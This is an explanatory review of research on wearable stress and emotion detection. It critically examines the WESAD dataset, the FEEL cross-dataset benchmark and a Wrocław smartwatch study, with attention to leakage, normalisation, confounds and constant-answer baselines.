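In 2018, researchers at Bosch and the University of Siegen released WESAD (Wearable Stress and Affect Detection), a dataset that has become the common benchmark for wearable stress recognition. *Introducing WESAD, a Multimodal Dataset for Wearable Stress and Affect Detection* (Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues, 2018) describes how they recruited 17 graduate students at a research facility and excluded two because of faulty sensors. The other 15 were 12 men and three women, with an average age of 27.5. Heavy smokers, pregnant women and people with mental disorders or chronic illness were not eligible.

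Each participant wore a chest device and an Empatica E4 wristband. The chest device recorded an electrocardiogram (ECG), breathing, skin conductance on the abdomen, muscle activity in the upper back, temperature and movement, sampling each signal 700 times a second. The wristband recorded the pulse by photoplethysmography (PPG), skin conductance, temperature and movement at much lower rates.

The session lasted about two hours and began with a neutral baseline of 20 minutes spent reading magazines. Participants then watched eleven funny clips, for six and a half minutes in total, and took a stress test. About half took the test first. They did a seven-minute guided meditation after the clips and another after the test to calm down, but the published classifiers did not use the meditation data.

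The stress test was a version of the Trier Social Stress Test, which combines public speaking with mental arithmetic. Researchers have run the Trier test in more than 4,000 sessions, according to *Stress Detection Using Wearable Physiological and Sociometric Sensors* (2026). The standard form, described in *Human Stress Assessment* (2022), has ten minutes of anticipation followed by ten minutes of speech and arithmetic in front of an audience. Schmidt and colleagues allowed only three minutes to prepare. Participants then spoke for five minutes about their strengths and weaknesses to a panel of three people they believed were human resources specialists. For the next five minutes, they counted down from 2,023 in steps of 17, starting again whenever they made a mistake. They were not told until the end that the panel members were researchers.

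The stress test worked, according to participants' questionnaires. Average self-rated arousal was 6.8 after the test, compared with 2.5 after reading, and average valence was 4.5, compared with 6.7. The comedy clips had much less effect, with arousal at 3.0 and valence at 7.5. However, "stress" only roughly describes what people felt in front of the panel. They reported feeling more engaged and worried than distressed, and their score for positive affect, which includes feeling energetic and concentrated, also rose.

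### From a sensor trace to a prediction

Turning these recordings into a stress classifier takes several steps, and choices at each step can change the final score.

The first step is cleaning the signals. Schmidt and colleagues removed changes in skin conductance faster than five cycles a second, which are too quick to come from sweat glands. They filtered the breathing signal to keep rhythms of roughly 6 to 21 breaths a minute, and used an algorithm to find each heartbeat.

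The WESAD researchers cut the physiological signals into 60-second windows, each starting a quarter of a second after the one before. About 36 minutes of usable recording per person yielded roughly 133,000 windows across all participants. They labelled each window by the condition in which it was recorded, so every window from the interview counted as "stress".

Software then computed features for each window, including average heart rate, several measures of heart rate variability (HRV), the number of skin conductance responses, and how much the length of out-breaths varied. The model receives only these features and a label for each window.

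Many later studies add per-person normalisation, although Schmidt and colleagues describe none. It expresses each value relative to the person's own average:

normalised value = (value − person's mean) / person's standard deviation

The invented example of Ana, Ben and Chloe from the first section shows why this helps. Chloe's heart rate was 68 at rest and 78 under stress, and a model trained on Ana and Ben misclassified all her windows. If each person has as many calm windows as stressed ones, normalisation turns all three resting rates into −1 and all three stressed rates into +1, and the model classifies every window correctly.

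However, the calculation used Chloe's stressed windows before the model had classified them. Suppose she instead has an uneventful day on which her heart rate alternates between 66 and 70. Her mean is 68 and her standard deviation is 2, so a rate of 70 becomes +1 and the model classifies it as stress. This problem does not appear in a laboratory session that always includes a stress test.

Chai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact Annotations Partially Substitute for Per-User Calibration*, measured how much the choice of normalisation data affects performance. They trained a neural network to classify the three WESAD conditions from wrist skin conductance alone, and tested it on people who were not in the training data. Its F1 score was 0.50 when they normalised with averages from the training participants, as a device would have to do on first use, and 0.68 when they used the new person's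 entire recording. Always answering "baseline" scores 0.23. Only five of the 50 published WESAD studies they checked stated which data the normalisation came from, so readers cannot tell which kind of performance the other 45 report.

The last steps are to train a classifier and test it. Schmidt and colleagues compared five standard methods, and linear discriminant analysis and AdaBoost did best. Linear discriminant analysis finds the weighted sum of features that best separates the groups. AdaBoost builds a series of decision trees, each giving more weight to the examples earlier trees got wrong. They scored all five with a leave-one-subject-out test.

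### Near-copies in the test set

The leave-one-subject-out test matters even more when windows overlap, because neighboring windows are nearly identical. One window of Ana's speech might run from second 100 to second 160 and the next from 100.25 to 160.25, so the two share 59.75 of their 60 seconds. If her heart rate was 70 beats a minute in the quarter-second that drops out and 90 in the quarter-second that comes in, the window's average rises by only 0.08 beats a minute.

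Suppose researchers shuffle all the windows and hold back a random fifth for testing. Each test window then has a 96 per cent chance of having at least one of its two immediate neighbours in the training data. A model can find that near-copy and repeat its label without having learned anything about stress. If someone randomly reassigned each participant's condition labels, so that Ana's speech counted as "amusement" and Ben's as "baseline", the model would still score almost perfectly on the shuffled test because neighbouring windows would still share a label, but it would be guessing on a new person.

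This is leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the model during training. The effect can be large. Chai and colleagues' best network for first use had an F1 score of 0.997 on randomly shuffled windows but 0.58 on new people.

Researchers have largely stopped training and testing on the same participants. Liu and Ning (2026), in *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection*, reviewed 22 studies that used only skin conductance and found seven that did this, all from 2022 or earlier. Other kinds of leakage persist even when the test is on new people. Some studies chose the features that worked best on the test data. The highest WESAD accuracy in the review, 98.6 per cent for stress against non-stress, comes from a study that scaled its features and tuned its settings on all 15 people before the leave-one-subject-out test.

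Overlapping windows do not leak test data into training if all of a person's windows are held out together. They do make the dataset look larger than it is, since the 133,000 windows contain only 15 stress tests. The effect of overlap on training is less clear. In one study in Liu and Ning's review, the F1 score of every classifier rose by more than 11 percentage points when the step between WESAD windows was increased from 0.25 to 30 seconds. But when Chai and colleagues increased the step from 0.25 to 15 seconds, with averages from the training participants, the F1 score of their basic network fell from 0.50 to 0.37.

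### The scores, from 2018 to 2026

The table gives Schmidt and colleagues' best accuracy for each set of signals, tested on people left out of training. The two-class task separates stress from everything else, and the three-class task separates reading, comedy and stress.

| Signals | Two classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the most common answer) | 69.9% | 53.1% |
| Wrist movement only | 71.7% | 57.2% |
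| Chest movement only | 73.9% | 56.6% |
| Breathing only | 88.1% | 72.4% |
| All wrist physiology | 88.3% | 76.2% |
| All chest physiology | 93.1% | 80.3% |

The best two-class model had an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.41 for always predicting "no stress". The 0.91 is probably a little optimistic because it is the highest score from 80 combinations of classifier and sensors, all tested on the same 15 people. But choosing the highest score does not explain such a large gain over the baseline.

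The three-class result is weaker than its accuracy suggests. In the published breakdown of the best setup, the model recognised 92 per cent of reading windows and 88 per cent of stress windows, but only 35 per cent of comedy windows. It mistook more than half of the comedy windows for reading and about a tenth for stress. (The rows are labelled as the model's answers, but their totals match the true number of windows in each condition, so the row and column labels appear to be swapped.) Schmidt and colleagues attribute the confusion partly to how little the clips affected people.

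By 2026 the reported scores were much higher. *From Stress to Affect* (Hagos, Aryal and Burge, 2026) reports 99.02 per cent accuracy on the three-class task, also with a leave-one-subject-out test and scaling based only on the training participants. The combined wrist and chest signals were fed to a Transformer, a neural network that learns which moments in a sequence to weigh most heavily.

This figure warrants caution. Another network in the paper scores 91.1 per cent on wrist signals in one table and 98.2 per cent in another. The Transformer's accuracy also varied by only half a percentage point, supposedly across 15 people, while a simpler model in the same paper varied by 11 points. In 2018, individual accuracies on this task ranged from 69 to 98 per cent. The windows were only 2.5 seconds long, about three heartbeats. That is too short to estimate HRV, so the network did not learn the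 beat-to-beat variation that many consumer stress scores depend on.

Other recent results on new people are far lower. *DeepFeature* (2025), which uses a language model to design features, reached an AUROC of 80 (50 is guessing and 100 is perfect) on WESAD. That was slightly better than the strongest competing methods in the same test. AUROC and accuracy are different measures, but when one group gets 99 per cent accuracy and another gets an AUROC of only 80 on the same task, the details of the set-up matter a great deal.

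### What else separates a speech from a magazine

Even a correct score of 99 per cent would only show that the model can identify which part of the experiment a person was in, as Hagos and colleagues point out about their own result. The conditions differ in several ways besides stress, and a model can use any of those differences to classify them.

| | Reading | Comedy clips | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
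| Speaking | No | No | Yes |
| Posture | About half standing | About half standing | About half standing |
| Place in the session | Always first | Before or after the stress test | Before or after the clips |
| Mental effort | Low | Low | High |
| Audience | None | None | Panel of three |
| Self-rated arousal | 2.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 |

The researchers handled posture best. About half the participants stood in each condition, so a model could not identify stress by detecting who was standing. This avoids part of the problem that Quigley and colleagues identified in earlier versions of the Trier test. Schmidt and colleagues also point out that movement sensors alone did much worse than physiological sensors, which rules out a model that only recognises how people moved.

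Speaking is a more serious problem because only the stress test required participants to talk. When people talk, they breathe in quickly and breathe out slowly and unevenly. When Schmidt and colleagues trained a decision tree on all the signals, the most important feature by far was how much the length of the out-breath varied. Breathing was also the best single signal. They acknowledge that their classifiers may have partly learned to tell speaking from silence. A classifier using only the wristband, which has no breathing sensor, still reached 88 per cent accuracy, but it may also have relied on speech, which changes heart rhythm too.

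The order of the session could also raise a model's accuracy. Every participant read first, and about three quarters of the non-stress windows come from those first 20 minutes. Anything that drifts over two hours, such as skin temperature under a wristband, would help a model distinguish reading from the later tasks. Swapping the order of the clips and the stress test controls for drift when comparing those two, but not when comparing either with reading.

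This protocol cannot separate effort from stress. Subtracting 17 from 1,836 is hard work even for someone who enjoys it, and participants never did arithmetic without a panel watching. The protocol cannot separate arousal from stress either, because the only strongly activating condition was also the unpleasant one. A model that measured only bodily arousal could therefore do very well on the two-class task. WESAD has no examples of people who are activated, talking and happy, like the woman laughing over coffee in the first section, so a model trained on it has no data from which to learn that her state is not stress.

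One remedy would be to add a condition in which people talk to a friendly listener or do sums alone for fun. Without such a condition, more participants or better networks would not reveal which cue a model depends on. Like WESAD, *Stress Detection Using Wearable Physiological and Sociometric Sensors* counts the speaking and arithmetic tasks as stress and the neutral tasks as non-stress.

WESAD provides good evidence that the strong stress of performing in front of a critical panel can often be distinguished from quiet rest, even in people whose data were not used to train the model and even with a wristband. The questionnaires show that participants did feel different, and the 88 per cent accuracy is well above the 70 per cent from never answering "stress". The data come from healthy young adults in one laboratory and provide little evidence about milder, everyday stress.

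High accuracy is also weak evidence that the classifier tracks how stressed someone feels. Using all the physiological signals, Schmidt and colleagues found that two-class accuracy ranged from 82 to 100 per cent across participants. If the model were tracking felt stress, it should have done best on the people whose ratings changed most between conditions, but the correlations between accuracy and rating change were weak. With only 15 people, a real link could easily have gone unnoticed. Schmidt and colleagues argued that the large differences between participants were a reason to build personal models, and suggested training them on the questionnaire answers, which their own classifiers had not used.

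## Testing across nineteen datasets: the FEEL benchmark

The WESAD scores come from one laboratory and one stress test, so they can't show whether a model would work on recordings made elsewhere. *Evaluating the Reproducibility of Physiological Stress Detection Models* (Mishra, Sen and colleagues, 2020) examined this problem in controlled settings, which it called a prerequisite for tackling it in daily life. *Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility to Consumer Wearable Sensors* (Amin, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) found that most studies still used a single dataset and rarely tested models across devices, populations or conditions.

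*FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader test, using 16 kinds of model to classify arousal and valence from electrodermal activity (EDA) and photoplethysmography (PPG) in 19 public datasets. Some results look encouraging, such as an F1 score of 0.79 on laboratory recordings for models trained on recordings from daily life. However, the class counts in the appendix show that many of the benchmark's best scores are about what a program would get by giving the same answer every time.

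### The datasets and the models

The datasets have between 11 and 88 participants each. Eleven come from laboratories, where people mostly watched video clips or did mental tasks, and three from semi-realistic settings such as an online job interview. Four come from daily life: nurses at work during the pandemic (NURSE), students in lectures (LAUREATE), people with alcohol use disorder (ADARP), and 88 people who wore a wristband for five days (DAPPER). One combines laboratory tasks with working from home. Fourteen of the 19 used the Empatica E4 wristband.

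The models fall into four families. Two models are standard classifiers that use handcrafted features, which are quantities researchers choose in advance. There are 15 features for EDA, such as the number and size of skin conductance responses, and 36 for PPG, mostly measures of heart rate variability (HRV). Four models are neural networks that use the same features, and three are neural networks that take the raw signal. The other seven are versions of one pretrained model.

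Singh and colleagues scored the first nine models with a leave-one-subject-out test. They trained the pretrained model on half of the participants and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. They also rescaled each person's features using that person's minimum and maximum. This rescaling can raise scores above what a device could achieve on first use, as the WESAD results showed.

### Matching a recording with a sentence

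The pretrained model learned through contrastive language-signal pretraining (CLSP) on EEVR, a dataset of 37 people who watched virtual-reality videos and then described their feelings in interviews. One network turns a physiological recording into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a description. Training makes the two lists similar when the recording and description belong together and different when they do not.

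The model can then classify a new recording without further training (zero-shot use). It compares the recording with two sentences, one describing high arousal ("a racing heart or tense body") and one describing low arousal. If the similarity is 0.62 for the first and 0.48 for the second, it classifies the recording as high arousal.

Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned the model by training a small extra network to adjust the sentences to each recording. They used 5, 25 or 50 per cent of the samples from the training half, which is at most about a quarter of the whole dataset, and none of these samples came from the people used for testing. A new user would not have to supply labels, but somebody would still have to collect labelled data with the same device in the same setting.

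Versions of CLSP scored best in 71 of the 114 comparisons across 19 datasets, two tasks and three sets of signals (EDA, PPG or both). Seven of the 16 entries were versions of CLSP, so it had more chances to score best than any other kind of model.

### Why handcrafted features did better than raw signals

Networks that learned from raw signals had the best score in only three of the 114 comparisons, and one of those three must be an error. For EDA arousal in WESAD, Singh and colleagues list an accuracy of 56 per cent and an F1 score of 0.83. With equal numbers of high and low segments, the highest F1 possible at that accuracy is 0.69. The same F1 score appears for the MAUS dataset, so somebody may have copied it into the wrong row.

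Small datasets are one likely reason for the poor results. A network given raw EDA has to learn from a few dozen people's data that brief rises in conductance matter, whereas a feature that counts those rises has that knowledge built in. Features also average out some of the noise from movement.

Input length probably mattered too. The raw-signal networks received windows of 60 samples, which is 15 seconds of EDA at four samples a second. If the PPG signal kept the E4's usual rate of 64 samples a second, 60 samples cover only about one heartbeat. A network can't learn how heartbeats vary from a single beat, so the comparison doesn't show that raw PPG signals are less useful in general.

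### How every label became "high" or "low"

The 19 datasets record very different things, including felt stress, anxiety, mental workload and the type of video clip. Singh and colleagues had to convert all of these into high or low arousal and positive or negative valence before they could compare models. Some of the conversions are hard to defend as measures of emotion:

| Dataset | Original information | Label in the benchmark |
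|---|---|---|
| WESAD | Quiet reading | Low arousal, negative valence |
| ScientISST MOVE | Running and jumping | High arousal, negative valence |
| Exercise | First two cycling sprints, then later ones | Positive valence, then negative |
| MAUS | Harder memory task | High arousal, negative valence |
| NURSE | No reported stress event | Low arousal, positive valence |
| ADARP | Reported stress without anxiety | Low arousal, negative valence |

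WESAD's participants did not find reading unpleasant, and they rated the comedy clips, which the benchmark counts as high arousal, as only slightly more arousing than reading. A high valence score on WESAD therefore shows that a model can separate comedy and meditation from reading and the stress test, not that it can separate pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones.

The conversions also contradict each other. Stress counts as high arousal for the nurses but as low arousal for the people in ADARP, a choice that Singh and colleagues made to balance that dataset. A model that learned from the nurses' data to label stress as high arousal would be marked wrong for doing the same on ADARP.

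In several datasets, the arousal and valence labels split the data in the same way. In MAUS, every hard task is labelled high arousal and negative valence, and every easy task is labelled low arousal and positive valence. This may help explain why EDA, which is normally a weak indicator of valence, gave the best valence score in 13 of the 19 datasets.

In DAPPER and ADARP, the labels also lose timing information, because one self-report applies to all the data recorded from two hours before the prompt to 15 minutes after it. If someone had an argument at noon and felt calm when prompted at two o'clock, the data from the argument would be labeled as calm.

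### How much better than a constant answer?

The benchmark's F1 scores are easy to misread because F1 is calculated for only one of the two classes. For arousal on LAUREATE, several models have an accuracy of 26.13 per cent and an F1 of zero. Exactly 26.13 per cent of the segments are low arousal, so these models must have predicted "low" for every segment, and F1 must be calculated only for "high".

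A program that always answers "high" therefore has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to p, the share of segments that are high:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

If half of the segments are high, the program scores 0.67. If 86 per cent are high, as in the job-interview dataset ForDigitStress, it scores 0.92. For valence, F1 counts the positive class. (The published class counts for valence seem to have their headings swapped, because they list MAUS's hard tasks as positive.)

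The MAUS results show how much F1 depends on which class is scored. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classified 71 per cent of segments correctly from EDA for both arousal and valence. The accuracies should match, because both labels divide the segments into the same two groups. But F1 was 0.79 for arousal and 0.49 for valence, because two thirds of the segments are "high" and one third are "positive".

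The next table sets the best published scores beside those of a constant answer, calculated from the class counts.

| Dataset | Arousal: best F1 | Arousal: always "high" | Valence: best F1 | Valence: always "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD (laboratory stress test) | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| ForDigitStress (job interview) | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| ScientISST MOVE (physical activities) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
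| DAPPER (daily life) | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| VERBIO (public speaking) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| ADARP (daily life) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| CASE (video clips) | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Differences of a few hundredths mean little, because many of the published scores are averages over people, while the scores for constant answers pool all segments. A model's predictions can also carry some information and still score below a constant answer, because F1 rewards answering "high" often. Even so, the results are poor overall. The best score was no higher than a constant answer in nine of the 19 datasets for arousal and 11 for valence.

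About 90 per cent of DAPPER's segments are positive, so its 0.94 for valence is not strong evidence of success in daily life. The model with the best arousal score on LAUREATE, 0.82, has an accuracy almost identical to the share of "high" segments, so it probably labelled every segment "high". ADARP has only 17 segments, three of them positive, which is too few to support any conclusion.

For arousal, the best score is more than 0.1 above the constant answer's score on only two datasets. One is ScientISST MOVE, where the task was to tell running and other vigorous activities from gentler ones. The other is WESAD, where comparisons between reading and a stress test have the problems described in the previous section.

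WESAD's highest scores are also inconsistent with each other. A random forest using EDA correctly identified which of four conditions applied 98.75 per cent of the time, but classified arousal as high or low with only 81 per cent accuracy. The condition determines the arousal label, so a model that can identify the condition should do at least as well on arousal.

The 0.99 for ForDigitStress needs similar caution. With PPG alone, the random forest's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.99 after Singh and colleagues applied SMOTE, which balances the classes by creating artificial examples between real ones. They describe applying SMOTE to datasets but don't say that they restricted it to the training data. If they applied it before separating the test data, training could have included artificial examples built partly from test recordings. However, a fine-tuned CLSP model reached 0.97 on the same interviews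 using both signals, so there may well be a real difference to detect.

Singh and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to the strength of the stimuli, the quality of the labels and noise in the signals. These explanations are plausible, but the paper's measure of noise is doubtful. It classifies all the PPG data in MAUS as distorted, although people sat still with a clinical sensor on a fingertip, but classifies none of the wristband data from UBFC-Phys as distorted, although people gave speeches.

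### Moving a model to a new setting, device or kind of label

In the cross-dataset tests, Singh and colleagues trained models on one group of datasets and tested them on another. They also trained on all but one dataset in a group and tested on the one left out. The table gives the best score for each transfer, again beside the score of a baseline that always gives the same answer.

| Trained on | Tested on | Arousal: best F1 | Arousal: always "high" | Valence: best F1 | Valence: always "positive" |
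|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily life | Laboratory | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Laboratory | Daily life | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Daily life | Other daily-life datasets | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Laboratory devices | Empatica E4 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Empatica E4 | Laboratory devices | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Empatica E4 | Custom wristband | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
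| Stimulus labels | Self-reports | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Self-reports | Stimulus labels | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Expert labels | Self-reports | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Transfer from stimulus labels to self-reports matters most for monitoring well-being because it tests whether a model can predict what people say they feel. The best score was 0.63, below the 0.72 that always answering "high" would score. Singh and colleagues suggest that stimulus labels miss personal differences in emotion. But models trained on stimulus labels did no better on other stimulus-labelled datasets, where the best score was 0.61, so the mismatch between labels can't fully explain the poor transfer.

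The conclusions about custom wearables and expert labels each rest on only one dataset, because only DAPPER used a custom wristband and only ForDigitStress has expert labels. Singh and colleagues conclude that models trained on the E4 transfer well to custom wearables because they reached 0.82 for valence, but nearly every segment in DAPPER is positive. The zero-shot model reached 0.91 for arousal on expert labels, but always answering "high" in ForDigitStress would give 0.92.

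Only the transfer from daily life to the laboratory clearly beat a constant answer for both arousal and valence. For nine of the 11 laboratory datasets, its valence score of 0.79 is also higher than the best score of any model trained on that same dataset. It would be surprising if training on recordings of nurses and students worked better than training on recordings from the experiment itself, so the way Singh and colleagues calculated the scores may partly explain the result.

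### Why would daily-life models do worse on daily life?

When models were trained on one daily-life dataset and tested on another, the best score was only 0.49. This is surprisingly low, given that models trained on daily-life data can work on laboratory data. Singh and colleagues attribute it to how much daily-life data varies. That is probably part of the reason, but there are at least three others.

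The first is how FEEL combined the scores. Within a group, it averaged the results over the datasets left out, so ADARP's 17 segments counted as much as DAPPER's 3,001. It describes no such averaging for transfers between groups, which suggests that the segments were pooled. A program that always answers "positive" scores 0.95 on DAPPER, 0.43 on LAUREATE, 0.30 on ADARP and 0.26 on NURSE, which averages 0.49, but it scores 0.83 if the segments from all four are pooled. The gap between 0.79 and 0.49 could therefore arise even if the models were equally good in both tests.

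Singh and colleagues also compared unequal numbers of models, quoting the best of nine for transfers between groups but trying only two within groups. Suppose all nine models have a true F1 of 0.60 and each measured score is off by about 0.05 at random. The best of nine would then average about 0.67, and the best of 27, from trying nine models on each of three sets of signals, about 0.70. The extra models can't explain the whole gap, because the random forest was one of the two tested within groups. It scored up to 0.78 for valence when trained on daily-life data and tested on the semi-realistic datasets, but no model scored above 0.42 when tested on other daily-life data.

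Third, the same label can mean different things in different daily-life datasets, as with stress in NURSE and ADARP. Leaving out DAPPER also removes 70 per cent of the daily-life segments from training, whereas a model tested on the laboratory group can train on all the daily-life segments.

Some independent evidence suggests that daily-life data is hard to learn from. In *How Laboratory Experiments Can Be Exploited for Monitoring Stress* (2020), models trained in the laboratory detected daily-life stress more accurately than models trained on daily-life data. The researchers attributed this to the subjectivity of daily-life self-reports. This result supports training on laboratory data but does not explain why models trained on daily-life data should do well in the laboratory.

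The 0.79 is therefore weak evidence that training on daily-life data makes models robust. A fairer comparison would use the same model, the same averaging method and a constant-answer baseline in every test. The benchmark's lead researcher later took a more cautious view of practical use than its headline scores suggest. In the thesis *Towards Human-Centered Data-Driven Emotion Recognition*, Singh (2026) writes that wearables' ability to infer emotional states reliably and support mental well-being monitoring in real life "remains limited".

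### Age and gender

Singh and colleagues also tested whether models transfer between men and women, and between people aged 18 to 25 and people over 25. For arousal, the trained models scored between 0.43 and 0.58, whether or not the training and test groups matched. For valence, they scored higher when the groups differed. Models trained on women scored up to 0.71 on men, but models trained on men scored at most 0.53 on other men.

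Singh and colleagues conclude that bodily signs of valence carry over between demographic groups more easily than signs of arousal. But there is no obvious reason why women's data should predict men's feelings better than men's own data does. The within-group tests again used fewer models and averaged over left-out datasets, which could produce the same pattern.

The zero-shot results add to the doubt. The same pretrained model, using EDA, scored 0.69 for valence in both men and women, but only 0.14 to 0.16 when participants were grouped by age. Seven of the nine datasets are the same in both tests, so such a large drop is hard to explain except as an error in one of the tables. Results for older adults also can't be separated out, because everyone over 25 is in one group. Singh and colleagues did not test differences in health or culture.

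## Detecting intense emotion in daily life: the Wrocław smartwatch experiment

FEEL could not determine why models perform poorly on data from daily life, because its datasets differed in device, question and scoring. Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski (2026) avoided most of these differences in *Take it Personally*. Their group at Wrocław University of Science and Technology gave 48 people the same smartwatch for four weeks and asked them the same question about intense emotion. The researchers then trained one kind of neural network to detect both physical activity and intense emotion from the pulse. When tested on people it had not been trained on, it recognised activity but detected intense emotion no better than chance.

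### Learning from unlabelled pulse recordings

A watch can record the pulse all day, while its wearer reports feelings only a few times, so most of the data has no label. Self-supervised learning uses the unlabelled data by training a network on a task whose answers are already in the recording. The network, called an encoder, learns to turn a stretch of signal into a list of numbers that summarises it. Researchers can then use the few labels they have to train a small classifier on those numbers.

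Kunc and colleagues cut the pulse recordings of 22 people into 2,246,171 ten-second windows, about 6,200 hours in total, or ten hours per person per day. They trained the encoder on two tasks. In one, it had to predict the later part of a window from the earlier part. In the other, software made two slightly altered copies of each window, for instance by adding a little noise, and the encoder had to match them, much as CLSP learned to match recordings with descriptions. The alterations had to be small because large ones would destroy the shape of the pulse wave.

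The usual penalty for the copying task is:

penalty = −ln [ e^(s/τ) / (e^(s/τ) + e^(d₁/τ) + e^(d₂/τ) + …) ]

Here s is the similarity between the two copies, d₁ and d₂ are the similarities to other windows, and τ is a constant. If s is 0.9, the other similarities are 0.3 and 0.1, and τ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.41. If training lowers the 0.3 to −0.5, the penalty drops to 0.23.

Neither pretraining task involves emotion. The hope is that an encoder has to capture heart rate, rhythm and wave shape to tell windows apart, and that these features will later help a classifier. To measure what pretraining added, Kunc and colleagues compared the encoder with an identical network that started from random weights. They tested each network frozen, training only the classifier, and fine-tuned, training the whole network.

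### One question about intensity

The emotion test used 24 people whose recordings were not used in pretraining. A phone app asked them, "Did you feel an intense emotion x minutes ago?" They could answer yes, no or "I don't know", and the researchers discarded the "I don't know" answers. Intense joy and intense grief both count as "yes", so a model does not have to distinguish pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. That should make this one of the easier emotion tasks for a pulse sensor.

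The participants gave 1,475 reports of intense emotion and 1,591 of no intense emotion, an average of 128 reports each. The proportion of each answer varied widely from person to person. Kunc and colleagues paired each answer with the ten seconds of pulse data centred on the moment it referred to.

The researchers used two sets of activity labels. The first came from a laboratory, where eleven students and staff connected with the research team had each done seven five-minute activities. Four were seated (resting, paced breathing, raising an arm and tapping), and three were on a treadmill at 1, 5 and 9 km/h. The second set covered daily life, and the researchers used the watch's movement sensor to label the windows from the emotion test as still or moving.

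The table shows results from leave-one-subject-out tests. Each figure is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a model that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5 on a two-class task.

| | Laboratory: seated or treadmill | Laboratory: seven activities | Daily life: still or moving | Daily life: intense emotion or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
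| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Random start, frozen | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Pretrained, frozen | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Random start, fine-tuned | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Pretrained, fine-tuned | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.46 |

The two daily-life columns are the best comparison because they share the same people, watch and recordings. The pretrained encoder scored 0.87 to 0.88 for movement but only 0.45 to 0.46 for emotion. As in FEEL, the researchers rescaled each person's data, so these scores may be higher than the encoder would achieve when someone first uses it.

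But the activity test is easier than it looks. Movement shakes a wrist sensor, so a network can recognise a runner by the distortion in the signal without detecting any change in the heart. Even the frozen network with random settings scored 0.81 in daily life. Kunc and colleagues also removed ambiguous activity cases, such as sitting in a car on a bumpy road, which cut the number of windows from 3,066 to 2,165, but they did not remove borderline cases of emotion.

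Once the whole network could learn, pretraining added only 0.02 in daily life, and 0.04 and 0.05 in the laboratory. The abstract's "almost 5-fold" improvement on the seven activities is a comparison with guessing, and the network without pretraining had already improved on guessing about fourfold. The activity test shows that the recordings were usable and that the encoder retained information about movement, but not that it retained the subtler heart changes an emotion might cause.

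### What a person's own reports added

In a second experiment, Kunc and colleagues split each person's days chronologically, using the first 30 per cent for training, the next 20 per cent for tuning and the last half for testing. If the reports were spread evenly across the days, an average person would have supplied about 38 for training and 26 for tuning.

The researchers compared three kinds of training, testing each on the same final days. Models trained only on other people's data scored 0.42 to 0.44. Adding the person's own early reports raised the range to 0.44 to 0.47. Personal models, trained only on the person's own reports, scored 0.53 to 0.54, compared with 0.49 for guessing. Pretraining the personal models on 6,200 hours of other people's recordings did not change their scores.

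The researchers checked the gain with Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which rank each person's difference in score by size and test whether gains outweigh losses. The fine-tuned personal model with pretraining beat guessing (p = 0.012), always predicting the most common answer (p = 0.009), training on mixed data (p = 0.007) and training on other people alone (p = 0.004). The improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it is small. For someone who answers "yes" and "no" equally often, a score of 0.54 means getting roughly 54 reports in 100 right, compared with 50 by flipping a coin.

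Scores also varied greatly between people, with a standard deviation of 0.16, about three times the average gain over guessing. Kunc and colleagues report that 19 of the 24 people had their best result when training included their own data. But two of the three kinds of training included that data, so chance alone would produce about 16 such people.

A few people may account for part of the average gain. A constant answer can score at most 0.5 for anyone who gave both answers during the test days, but its average in this experiment was 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so it must have scored well above 0.5 for somebody. Some people probably gave only one of the two answers in those days, so a constant answer scored a perfect 1 for them. Two such people would produce these figures. If the personal models also scored 1 for these two by repeating their usual answer, the models' average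 for the other 22 people would be only 0.50. Two people could not produce the significant Wilcoxon results on their own, but they could raise the average gain above the gain for most participants.

### Is emotion too personal, or was the test too hard?

Kunc and colleagues conclude that emotional experience is too subjective for general pulse patterns to capture, which fits the theory of constructed emotion. But if differences between people were the main obstacle, personal models should have done well, and they barely beat guessing. The personal models may have had too few reports to learn from, but the way the researchers collected the data could also explain much of the failure.

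An earlier emotion detector triggered many of the questionnaires. The app monitored participants' bodily signals and sent a prompt when a model assigned a high probability to intense emotion. Suppose the woman from the café wears such a watch. Her pulse quickens as she laughs with her friend, and she answers "yes" to a prompt about whether she felt an intense emotion. Later her pulse quickens again as she climbs the stairs to her flat, and she answers "no" to a second prompt. Both recordings show a fast pulse, while a calm hour on the sofa may never enter the data because it triggers no prompt. The new model then has to correct the first detector's mistakes using one of the signals that may have caused them.

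The app also sent some prompts at random, and participants could report events themselves, but Kunc and colleagues do not give separate results for these. Testing only on the random prompts would show how well the encoder works over an ordinary day. It might do better there, since prompting with the detector had produced over 37 per cent more emotion reports than random prompting. Bodily signals may therefore carry some information about intense emotion that this test could not show. Still, the difficult cases matter in practice, because a watch that offers support when it detects distress would have to distinguish distress from the physical effects of climbing stairs.

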